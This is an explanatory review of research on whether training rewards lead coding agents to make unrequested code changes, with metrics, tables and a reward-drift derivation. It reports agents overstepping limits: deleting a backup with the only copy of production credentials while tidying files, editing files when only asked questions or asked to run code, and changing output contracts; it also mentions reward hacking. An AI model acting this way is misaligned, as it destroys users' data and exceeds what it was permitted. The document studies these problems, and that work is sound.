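# Do Training Rewards Cause Coding Agents to Make Changes Nobody Asked For?

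## What is an unrequested code change, and how are coding agents rewarded in training?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read a project's files, run commands and edit code, usually in response to a request in plain English. Agents often change more than the request called for, sometimes far more, even on a tiny job. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a short Python function with an off-by-one error, meaning that a boundary was one position away from where it should have been. Changing one line fixes the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions, masking of missing values and resampling of a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests.

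The example is clean but slightly artificial, because GPT-5.4 was answering a single prompt with no project to explore, and the study's standard request ended "Fix and complete my function", which arguably invites a little extra. The wording can't explain everything, though. Zhu and colleagues sent the identical input to 20 models, and among those whose five attempts all passed the tests, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Much of the difference therefore comes from the models themselves. A popular explanation is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and that this training rewarded the extra work.

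### What counts as unrequested

An unrequested change is any edit in an agent's final patch that the user did not ask for and that was not needed to fulfill the request. The patch is the full set of changes the agent submits.

The words "nor needed" matter because almost no request lists every line of code it requires. A bug report, for example, doesn't mention the helper function that the repair will call. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) counts an edit outside the target functions as extra only if the human developers made no matching edit and the target functions do not mechanically depend on it. Imports, type definitions and new helpers that the target code uses are therefore exempt.

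Over-editing is a narrower term for making a correct fix that changes more existing code than the fix requires, as GPT-5.4 did. An agent that repairs a bug in one line and then writes a new page of documentation has made an unrequested change without over-editing, and so has an agent that edits files when the user only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026) tested for the second case in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. Every message from their simulated user was a "how" or "why" question, such as why some piece of code is slow, and they checked whether the agent did anything beyond reading.

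Extra code also needs to be separated from extra tests and documentation, because an extra branch in working code can change what the program does, while a reviewer may welcome a new test. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, classify each block of a patch as code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting. They exclude test edits from their main measure because SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real GitHub issues, resets the test files before grading, so tests an agent writes don't affect the result.

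Some agent actions never appear in the patch. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four agent products to tidy a directory of five files. Two of the files were trash, and one was a backup holding the only copy of a production system's credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either writes something or reads a sensitive location. *SNARE* (2026) points out that benchmarks that measure only task completion count such runs as successes. These actions are related to unrequested code changes and may share some causes with them, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other, because deleting a credentials file is a matter of permission, while adding an unneeded input check is a matter of taste and review effort.

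### The stages of training

Developers build a coding model in several stages, and a habit of editing too much could enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text and code. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes the full training pipeline of one NVIDIA model, reports pretraining on 25 trillion tokens. Nobody scores a model's edits at this stage. The model learns whatever patterns the text contains, including how programmers tend to write functions.

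In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. For a coding agent, these are often trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes recording edits, tool calls and test outcomes so that the model would learn the whole cycle of editing, running and testing. The NVIDIA team took its software engineering trajectories from another company's model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's habits as well as its skill, and Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-480B's passing repairs went somewhat further beyond the minimal fix than the average model's did. The choice of tasks may matter too. One of the fine-tuning sets in *Nemotron 3 Super* has about 15,000 tasks that call for a solution written from scratch and only about 3,000 that start from an existing repository.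 A model trained mostly on writing new code gets little practice at leaving existing code alone, though the report does not test whether this affects the size of its edits.

In preference training, people or other models compare two outputs and pick the one they think is better. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by predicting which one a judge would prefer. They then train the main model to raise that score, and no step requires running the code.

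In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a program replaces the judge. It checks the model's attempt at a task, and the result becomes the reward. Code suits this unusually well because, as the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues, running unit tests verifies correctness directly and at scale. Some developers combine the two sources of reward. The Trinity team prefers objective checks and falls back on a learned reward model for prompts with no clear right answer. Developers have also tried replacing tests with reward models in code training. According to *CodeScaler* (2026), which proposes its own such model, earlier attempts often suffered from unstable training and from reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

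The order of the stages varies. NVIDIA ran three rounds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning: one on tasks with checkable answers, one on software engineering, and a final one on human preferences. Because the final round used a reward model's score, the released model's behavior is harder to explain by test-based rewards alone.

### One training episode

Goel and colleagues explain their method with an invented case in which a user reports that calling `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. In training, the software around the model (the harness) starts the agent inside a container, a sealed copy of the project with everything needed to run it, and gives it the report.

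The agent looks through the code and reproduces the error with a scratch script. It adds a check on the input's type, then a debug logging line, and then writes the fix. Finally, it renames a local variable and deletes the scratch script. The patch it submits has four separate blocks: the type check, the logging line, the fix and the renaming.

The grader then runs the task tests, which the agent usually cannot see. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass on the patched code. In this example, one such test checks that `parse_date("")` returns `None`. Other tests already pass on the original code and must still pass after the patch, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. In the software engineering round that *Nemotron 3 Super* describes, the reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it doesn't. A test-passing reward is one that depends only on whether the patch passes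 the task tests.

The four-block patch receives a reward of 1. To find out which blocks were needed to pass the tests, Goel and colleagues would revert them one at a time and rerun the tests. Reverting the fix makes a test fail, but reverting the type check, the logging line or the renaming does not, so a patch containing only the fix would have received the same reward. Because a developer may still want a block that the tests don't cover, they treat their count of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on the true excess. An ordinary training run doesn't include this check and computes a single reward for the whole patch.

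Some rewards give partial credit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model on 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of them repository tasks of the kind just described. Their reward is the fraction of target checks that the attempt passes, but it drops to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails. A patch that passes six of eight target checks would earn 0.75, or zero if it also failed a test of existing behaviour. The formula has no term for the size of the patch, but it does penalise unneeded edits that break behaviour the tests cover.

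### How the reward changes the model

A reward of 1 means little in isolation. On an easy task every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it may be a rare success worth learning from. Group-relative reinforcement learning handles this by sampling several attempts at the same task and comparing them with one another. The best-known version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024) and describes as normalising the rewards within each group of attempts. Written out, the advantage of attempt *i* in a group is

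advantage*ᵢ* = (reward*ᵢ* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the date bug under a binary reward.

| Attempt | What the patch contains | Task tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The fix alone | Pass | 1 | +1 |
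| B | The fix, a type check, a logging line, a renaming | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| C | A type check and a renaming, no fix | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| D | Nothing | Fail | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each advantage is either (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 or (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Attempts A and B both get +1. In the standard form of the method, an attempt's advantage applies to every token the model wrote in it. Training therefore reinforces the logging line in B as strongly as the fix, and discourages the type check in C as strongly as the failure to find the bug.

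If three of the four had passed, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success would have an advantage of roughly +0.58 and the failure −1.73. If all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however much the patches differ in size. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues, who sampled 16 attempts per task in their training runs, report subtracting a group mean but don't mention a standard deviation. Omitting the division changes the scale of the advantages within a group but not their order.

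### Three claims about the cause

"Training rewards made the agent do it" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about over-editing tend to slide between them.

One claim is that training rewards extra edits, meaning that a patch with them scores higher on average than the same patch without them. This could happen if added checks sometimes make the code pass a hidden test, or if a reward model gives higher scores to code that looks thorough. Training would then strengthen the agent's habit of making extra edits.

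A weaker claim is that extra edits neither raise nor lower the score, as with attempts A and B above, so training doesn't correct any tendency the model already had to make them. The reward would then help explain why the tendency persists, but not where it came from.

The remaining possibility is that unrequested changes come not from the reward but from the pretraining text, the trajectories used for fine-tuning, the wording of the request, or the harness and its instructions. This is compatible with a reward that neither encourages nor penalizes them, since a model could learn the habit at an earlier stage and the reward would not remove it.

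Developers' own remarks don't settle which of these explanations is right. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has reported that its Kimi K3 shows "excessive proactiveness", and Lim and Neo relay the company's speculation that training on long tasks caused this. Even if that is correct, the rewards for those tasks may have favoured taking initiative, or the tasks may have given the model no chance to practise restraint.

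Comparing finished models is the easiest way to look for evidence that training rewards cause unrequested changes, but it provides the weakest evidence. When Goel and colleagues ran 18 models in the same harness, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks on a subset of SWE-bench, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task against Claude's 0.34. The harness can't explain this difference because both models used the same one. But the models also differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, reward models and whatever rewards their developers used for coding tasks, and any of these could be the cause.

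Training runs that differ only in the reward are much more informative. Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on deliberately broken programs under several rewards, including one for correctness alone and one that also penalised edits beyond the known minimal fix. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in edit size between two of the resulting models must come from the reward. If penalising extra edits makes patches smaller, that shows a reward can suppress extra edits, but not that the correctness reward caused them, because the penalty would also shrink patches if the habit came from pretraining.

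Finding out where the habit began requires comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the reward favors extra edits, patches should grow between the checkpoint before reinforcement learning and the ones after it. If the reward neither favors nor penalizes extra edits, patch size may drift but should not grow steadily. If an earlier stage of training caused the habit, the extra edits should already appear in the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. However, even that checkpoint can reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, because a model fine-tuned on another model's trajectories may have inherited habits that the other model acquired in its own reinforcement learning.

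The comparison also has to measure the patch itself. The average number of agent turns rose from 50 to 130 during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-Coder-Next, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. Mehta and colleagues saw the median number of steps fall by 24 to 35% on two benchmarks. Both figures describe how long an agent works, and an agent can work for a long time but change only one line.

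## How much do coding agents change beyond the request, and what do they add?

The usual evidence that coding agents do too much is the size of their patches. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' patches for the same tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. The median system made 122% more changes, and its patches had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code. Goel and colleagues at Microsoft found that the median of the 18 models they studied changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did.

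Most of that ratio arises because the developer patches in the comparison leave out the developers' tests, while the agents' patches include every test the agents wrote. Test files account for 60% of all the lines that agents changed. Without them, the ratio falls to 1.09. For code blocks alone it is 0.86, so the median model changes slightly less code than the developers. The same mismatch may inflate Luo and colleagues' figure.

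Size also can't show whether a given line was needed, so finding out requires removing code. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 change almost the same amount of code relative to the developers (0.84 and 0.86 lines per developer line), but a larger share of GPT-6.1 Sol's blocks can be removed.

### Removing the blocks one at a time

Goel and colleagues collected 7,660 successful runs, in which the final patch passed the task tests, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI as the harness. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. The researchers split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, merging two blocks if only one unchanged line separated them and treating a new file as a single block. Then they tested each block by removing it, as in the `parse_date` example.

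For a patch with *k* blocks, let *nᵢ* be 1 if reverting block *i* makes the tests fail, and 0 if the tests still pass. The patch's necessity precision is the share of its blocks that the tests need:

necessity precision = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *nₖ*) ÷ *k*

Of the four blocks in the `parse_date` patch, only the fix has *n* = 1, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25. Deleting the logging line before submission would have raised the score to 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A patch containing only the fix would score 1.

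The measure can overstate the excess, because the tests don't cover some wanted code, but it can also understate it. An unrequested input check in the middle of a fix counts as needed because it belongs to the same block as the fix. A superfluous helper function and the line that calls it can also both count as needed, because removing only the helper breaks the call. A patch with a single code block gets a perfect code score however much unneeded code the block contains, and 56% of the SWE-bench patches have only one block.

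### Most of the extra blocks are tests

In the Microsoft study, "extra" blocks are all the test edits plus any other block that wasn't needed to pass the benchmark's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra blocks are tests, 21% are code, 13% are documentation, and 5% are comments and formatting. Calling the tests extra is a bit harsh, since they count as extra only because the benchmark doesn't grade them.

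To check whether the agents' added tests were useful, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code for 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68%, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77% for the hidden task tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the task tests missed.

Models also differ widely in how often they write tests. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its analysed patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. A score that penalised unneeded tests would therefore mostly measure how many tests a model writes, so Goel and colleagues rely on the score for code blocks alone.

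The mix is different on DeepSWE, where 58% of the extra blocks are code and only 26% are tests. DeepSWE tasks ask for new features, and the patches have about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks are short bug fixes, so results from that benchmark alone don't show that agents mainly add harmless tests in general.

### How much of the code is unneeded

On SWE-bench Verified, the average code score is 0.887, so about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch are unneeded. This average understates the problem because patches with only one block automatically score 1. Across all patches combined, about 26% of code blocks are unneeded (3,987 of roughly 15,190).

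Developers don't do better on this test. Their patches average 0.864 on the same benchmark, and 11 of the 18 models leave significantly less unneeded code than developers do. Four don't differ significantly from developers, and three (Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash) leave significantly more. On DeepSWE, the agents and developers score about the same, at 0.797 and 0.785 respectively.

However, the task tests probably miss a lot of wanted behaviour. By these tests, 33% of the developers' own code blocks are unneeded, and it's hard to believe that experienced maintainers wrote that much superfluous code. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check before counting a block as unneeded. GPT-6.1 Sol read the issue and the block, without seeing the task tests or the developer patch, and wrote short scripts that call the changed code and print what happens. The researchers ran these scripts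 on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer patch. If the developer patch behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as needed.

This check reverses the direction of the comparison with developers, but a looser rule, which counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour at all, restores the original direction.

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Gap in percentage points |
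|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it makes a task test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| It fails a test when removed, or makes the same change in behaviour as the developer patch | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| It fails a test when removed, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The reversal in the middle row comes largely from using the developer patch as the standard of what was wanted. The developer patch always matches itself, so any developer block that visibly changes behaviour passes automatically, which is why developers score 0.970 in both lower rows. A developer who added an unrequested improvement would get full credit for it, but an agent that made a different, equally sensible improvement would not. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for claiming that agents are tidier or messier than people.

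The scripts could examine 3,559 agent blocks that the tests didn't need. Of these, 35.5% did something that the developer patch also does, so the tests had missed it. Another 44.6% changed behaviour in a way the developer patch does not. On the inputs where these blocks made a difference, the developers' code behaved like the agent's code without the block. A further 11.5% had no visible effect. For the rest, the results were mixed or the developers' code matched neither version of the agent's code.

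That 44.6%, which is 1,586 blocks or about one in ten of all the code blocks in the SWE-bench patches, is the best available estimate of how much agent code is an unrequested change in behaviour. These blocks typically raise or suppress an error on some nearby input. The estimate depends on scripts written by a language model, and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, found behaviour changes somewhat less often when it judged a sample (81% of blocks against 89%). Nobody has yet asked human reviewers which of these blocks they would delete.

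### The extra code arrives with the fix

Agents often try several things before they find a bug, so the unneeded code may be left over from debugging. Goel and colleagues registered this hypothesis before running the study and said they would look for causes in training if debugging accounted for less than 15% of the unneeded blocks.

To test this idea, the researchers replayed each run and traced every block to the last step that changed it. They then used simple rules and GPT-6.1 Sol to label what the agent was doing at that step. Across all blocks, debugging steps accounted for 25.7% of the unneeded ones. This was below the 40% the researchers had required to support the idea, but above the threshold for rejecting it. However, nearly all of the unneeded blocks from debugging were tests that the agent had written before the fix. Among code blocks, debugging accounted for only 154 of 3,987,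 or 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge that they can reject the idea only if they count code blocks alone. That choice seems right, since a regression test is not a forgotten experiment.

Steps in which the agent was first writing its fix produced 83% of the unneeded code and about 87% of the needed code. Steps that revised the fix produced another 11% of the unneeded code. Of the code blocks from the initial fix, 25% were unneeded, against 29% of those from revisions. Agents write necessary and unnecessary code together, at a fairly steady ratio, rather than adding the extras in a separate phase. The `parse_date` patch is therefore a little misleading as an example, because its type check and logging line came from debugging. Real unneeded code is more like the patch's renamed variable, which the agent added while finishing the solution.

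Editing a patch after it already works is also not the main way agents add unrequested changes. In 4,860 of the SWE-bench runs, the agent got all of its own tests to pass, and in 3,035 of those it kept editing. When Goel and colleagues rewound those 3,035 runs to the first passing point, the number of code blocks fell by only 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269, and the code score rose from 0.700 to 0.710 under the stricter check. Nearly half of the later edits touched only tests, documentation or configuration, and many others cancelled each other out.

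Models write some unneeded code that they would drop on reflection. When Goel and colleagues showed models finished patches and asked them to justify every block of code, 66% of the blocks the models chose to drop were unneeded under the stricter check. But the models identified only 36% of the unneeded blocks and kept the rest even when asked to justify them.

### What models add when the smallest fix is known

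Removing blocks shows which parts aren't needed to pass the tests, but not how small the fix could have been. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions with working solutions from BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming problems, and added one or two small errors to each, such as swapping `<` for `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept only the cases where the original tests then failed, so undoing the change is a known minimal fix. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

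Their main measure is excess edit distance. The edit distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues ignore comments and formatting, and they divide the count by the length of the longer version. Writing *d* for this normalised distance,

excess = *d*(model's version, broken version) − *d*(minimal fix, broken version)

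Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model that makes the same replacement and also inserts 24 tokens of input checks produces a function of 124 tokens. Its distance is 25 ÷ 124, or about 0.20, so its excess over the minimal fix is about 0.19. The average excess among repairs that passed the tests was similar, at 0.195 across 50 settings, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two.

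A large excess could simply mean that the model found a different, equally good fix. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Leaving out ties, the developers found the lower-excess repair easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. One annotator also went through 100 high-excess repairs and found unnecessary edits in 79, valid alternative fixes (false alarms) in 17, and no clear answer in 4. The groups were small, and the three developers were acquaintances of the researchers, but the agreement is strong enough that the measure probably tracks something reviewers care about.

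GPT-5.5 labelled the passing repairs of five models by what they added, and a repair could get several labels. The table shows the labels for the most bloated repairs (an excess of at least 0.5) and for a larger group with a modest excess (0.1 to 0.3).

| Kind of addition | What the model does | Share of 530 repairs with excess of 0.5 or more | Share of 2,083 repairs with excess of 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
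| Defensive generalisation | Adds broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | 34.4% |
| Data-flow rewrite | Solves the problem again in a different way | 63.2% | 11.4% |
| Contract drift | Changes outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 29.3% |
| Feature accretion | Adds plotting or reporting extras | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| Dependency fallback | Adds backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Complete rewrites occur mostly in the extreme cases. In the modest group, the most common addition is a defensive check. One function in the study needed only a corrected condition to accept valid numeric strings, but GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, checks for infinite numbers, new plot labels, and separate handling for strings, lists and single values. Another function logged processor usage with one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed its bugs but also changed the output to a single JSON array, which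 could break any program that reads the log. Both repairs passed their tests.

A model may be biased when it labels work by its own family of models. On a sample, five models from different companies agreed fairly well on most of the labels, but only moderately on contract drift. The mix of habits varies by model. Excluding GPT-5.5's repairs lowers the share with defensive additions in the most bloated group from 64% to 53%, which implies a share of about 80% for GPT-5.5.

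The size of the excess also depends on the kind of bug. Errors in slice boundaries, which set where a selected part of a list begins and ends, led to the largest average excess, 0.353. Models fixed these errors more often than the other types that led to large edits, so difficulty can't explain the excess. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models take a wrong boundary as evidence of a missing safety check and start to treat the surrounding code as unreliable too.

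### Changes to things the request left alone

Both of these studies look only at patches that passed their tests. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents stay within the boundaries of a task, whether or not they succeed at it. Its roughly 7,400 small tasks, built from 115 real code projects, include completing a function, moving one to another file, deleting a file, and running existing code. The study tested three open-source agent frameworks, each with three models, along with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

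When asked to complete a function, agents changed its docstring, the text description they had been given to work from, in 2% to 59% of cases. These figures are labeled "Body Change", but for this type of task they count only changes to docstrings, not rewritten code. Claude Code had the lowest rate, and GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework had the highest. GPT-5 also had the highest rate of the three models in each of the other two frameworks, which suggests that the tendency comes from the model.

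Other violations depended more on the framework. When asked only to run or test existing code, agents modified existing files in up to 30% of cases, and OpenHands again had the worst result. Do and colleagues attribute this to a file tool that combines reading and writing, which leaves an agent able to write when it only needs to read. Goel and colleagues saw no comparable effect on unneeded code. Moving the same models from Copilot CLI to other harnesses changed their code scores by less than 0.02. The tools may affect which files an agent changes more than how much it writes in the right file.

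On the same jobs, Claude Code left behind files nobody had requested in 79% of cases. Some of these files may be legitimate work that the agent failed to clean up, because the instructions for the testing jobs allowed agents to create a separate test setup when necessary. How clearly the request states its limits also matters. In about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found that removing the text about what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate of overeager actions by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model they could compare.

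### Models differ, and skill does not explain how

On SWE-bench Verified, the average code score ranges from 0.765 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The three Gemini Flash models all score below 0.80, and the other 15 models all score above 0.87. Low scores therefore seem to be common to the Gemini Flash family, although Gemini 3.6 Flash does not stand out on DeepSWE. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, average excess ranges from 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for GPT-5, both with reasoning turned on.

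Models that solved more tasks did not tend to leave less unneeded code on either of two benchmarks. Goel and colleagues compared each model's code score with its resolve rate, the share of tasks it solves, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On SWE-bench Verified the correlation is −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. On DeepSWE it is −0.59, so the models that solve more of the long tasks also tend to leave more unneeded code. The DeepSWE correlation is still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model solved.

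Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on small repairs. Every setting that fixed at least 85% of the functions had an average excess below 0.15, and only one of the settings that fixed fewer than 80% did. Perhaps rewriting a whole ten-line function mostly creates chances to break it, while writing more code for a long feature request makes an agent more likely to cover what the hidden tests check. Or the stronger models may build more complete features, and the DeepSWE tests may not check all of them. The DeepSWE comparison includes only 17 models, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

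Newer models aren't consistently better or worse. Excess on small repairs fell from 0.44 with GPT-5 to 0.30 with GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Sol scores lower on code necessity than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.886 against 0.924, with overlapping margins of error), while Claude Haiku's code necessity score rose from 0.873 in version 4.5 to 0.913 in version 5.5.

The differences between these models are a problem for a simple version of the reward explanation. If training agents to pass tests were enough to make them over-edit, models from different companies that use such training should be more alike, unless the details of the training matter a great deal. The extra code is also already there when the agent's own tests first pass, so poor cleanup or later polishing would account for very little of it. A successful explanation has to account for why the agent writes a broader fix in the first place.

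## Does a reward for passing tests pay for extra edits, or only fail to penalise them?

As the date bug showed, a test-passing reward gives every successful patch the same score, whatever its size. The reward can still change how much an agent writes, because training also uses failed attempts. If these tend to be shorter than passing attempts at the same task, steering the model away from them pushes it towards longer patches, even though the reward doesn't measure length.

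### How patch size can drift when the reward ignores it

Take a single task and an agent that submits each possible patch *y* with probability π(*y*). The reward *R*(*y*) is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails, so the average reward equals the agent's pass rate on the task, *p*. GRPO belongs to a family of training methods called policy gradients. An idealised policy-gradient step multiplies the probability of each patch by 1 + η(*R*(*y*) − *p*), where η is a small step size. Passing patches become slightly more likely and failing ones slightly less. If *s*(*y*) is the size of the patch in lines, then

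change in average size = η × Σ π(*y*) (*R*(*y*) − *p*) *s*(*y*) = η × Cov(*R*, *s*)

Cov(*R*, *s*) is the covariance of reward and size, which is positive if larger patches pass more often and negative if smaller ones do. Because the reward takes only two values, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two averages. Write *m*₁ for the mean size of passing attempts and *m*₀ for the mean size of failing ones. The average of *R* × *s* is *p m*₁, since failing patches contribute nothing to it, and the average size of all attempts is *p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀. Therefore

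Cov(*R*, *s*) = *p m*₁ − *p* [*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀] = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Suppose the agent passes half the time, and passing patches average 30 lines while failing ones average 26. The covariance between passing and patch length is 0.5 × 0.5 × (30 − 26) = +1, so with a step size of 0.1 the average patch grows by 0.1 lines. If passing patches average 26 lines and failing ones 30, the covariance is −1 and patches shrink at the same rate. If the two averages are equal, patch length stays the same on average, even if the patches are already bloated.

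The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the agent passes half the time, and falls to 0.09 at a pass rate of 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which replaces this factor with its square root. This gives very easy and very hard tasks more relative weight but never reverses the direction of the effect.

The same formula works for a particular kind of edit. Let *s* be 1 if the patch contains, say, a type check and 0 if it doesn't. Then *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the shares of passing and failing attempts that contain one. In the group of four attempts described earlier, the type check appeared in one of the two successes and one of the two failures, so its net push is zero. The logging line appeared in one success and no failures, so by luck its net push is 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.125. Over many groups, a line that doesn't affect the tests should appear about as often in failures as in successes,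 and its net push should be close to zero. Training reinforces an irrelevant line each time it happens to be in a passing patch, but this doesn't create a steady incentive to write it.

A positive covariance between patch size and reward would not prove that the reward favours extra edits. One problem is that patch size includes the lines the fix needs. On a task that needs a change, an attempt that changes nothing has size zero and always fails, so an agent that often gives up early will write larger patches as it learns to persist. Measuring only the extra lines would be more informative.

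Another problem is that extra edits may merely accompany something that helps the agent pass tests. Suppose an agent sometimes works carefully, and its careful attempts find the bug more often and contain more input checks. Training will strengthen the careful style and make the checks more common too, even if deleting them would never change a score.

The derivation also assumes that training can adjust each patch's probability independently. Real models use shared parameters for all their behaviour, so training on one task can change what they do on others.

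### Are passing patches larger or smaller than failing ones?

In most published comparisons, failing patches are larger than successful ones. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, reports this for every agent it tested except Claude 4.6. Codex 5.3's median failed patch changed 758 lines, while its median successful patch changed 485. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes an open-weight repair agent, reports that patches in SWE-bench Verified added a median of 3 lines for resolved tasks and 8 for unresolved tasks. The agent resolved 81.7% of the tasks where it changed one to four lines and 41.7% of those where it changed more than 100.

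These comparisons mix different tasks, and hard tasks tend to need more code, so failing patches can look bloated just because models tend to fail on large jobs. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which tests repairs to mobile apps, measured the size of the correct reference fix instead of the agent's patch. The median reference fix was 7 lines for tasks that models resolved and 106 for tasks they didn't. If the gaps also held within each task, a test-passing reward would make patches smaller, but these comparisons don't show whether they do.

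This can mislead badly. Suppose an agent makes the same number of attempts at an easy task and a hard one.

| Task | Pass rate | Mean lines, passing attempts | Mean lines, failing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 62 | 60 |
| Both pooled | 0.5 | 17 | 55 |

When the data from the two tasks are pooled, failing patches are more than three times as long as passing ones. Within each task, however, passing patches are two lines longer. Group-relative training compares attempts only with others at the same task, so it would make patches longer on both tasks.

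The Kozuchi study comes closest to correcting for differences in task difficulty. Its statistical model includes how often other systems solved the same task, as a proxy for difficulty. After that adjustment, patch size was no longer significantly related to success. This is weak evidence that the true gap is small, but the study covers only one agent, and a proxy can't fully remove differences between tasks.

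The direction of drift depends on the mean sizes of passing and failing patches from repeated attempts at the same task, which none of these studies reports. Goel and colleagues graded only successful patches and left failures to future work. The training reports discussed earlier track turns or steps during reinforcement learning, not patch size, and Zhu and colleagues' correctness-only training run has no untrained baseline measured in the same setup. The missing sizes should be easy to get, because anyone who uses group-relative training already has groups of passing and failing patches for the same task and would only have to count the lines.

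### Extra code as insurance against hidden tests

Extra edits could still plausibly increase the reward sometimes, because an agent usually can't see the task's tests and the request may be vague about what counts as a correct fix. If the agent is unsure whether a test will use `None` as an input as well as an empty string, it can hedge by adding code to handle both in case they are tested.

Whether hedging pays depends on two chances. Let *a* be the chance that an extra edit rescues a patch that would otherwise fail, and *b* the chance that it breaks one that would otherwise pass. Without the edit, a share 1 − *p* of patches fail and a share *p* pass, so the edit changes the pass rate by

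net gain = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

and it pays only if (1 − *p*)*a* exceeds *pb*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.02, an agent that passes 60% of the time gains 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.02 = +0.008. An agent that passes 90% of the time gets 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.02 = −0.013, and would do better to leave the edit out. The break-even pass rate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), or about 71%. A better agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil, so hedging should stop paying as agents improve.

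These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative, but they show how weak a real incentive could be. A gain of 0.008 is less than one extra pass per hundred attempts, and the difference would reach two standard errors only after around 30,000 attempts with the edit and as many without it. Large training runs may well include that many. But if the edit is ten lines long and appears in half of all attempts, passing patches would be only 0.08 lines longer than failing ones on average. A simple comparison of patch sizes could easily miss that difference, so a better experiment would add or remove the edit and run the tests again.

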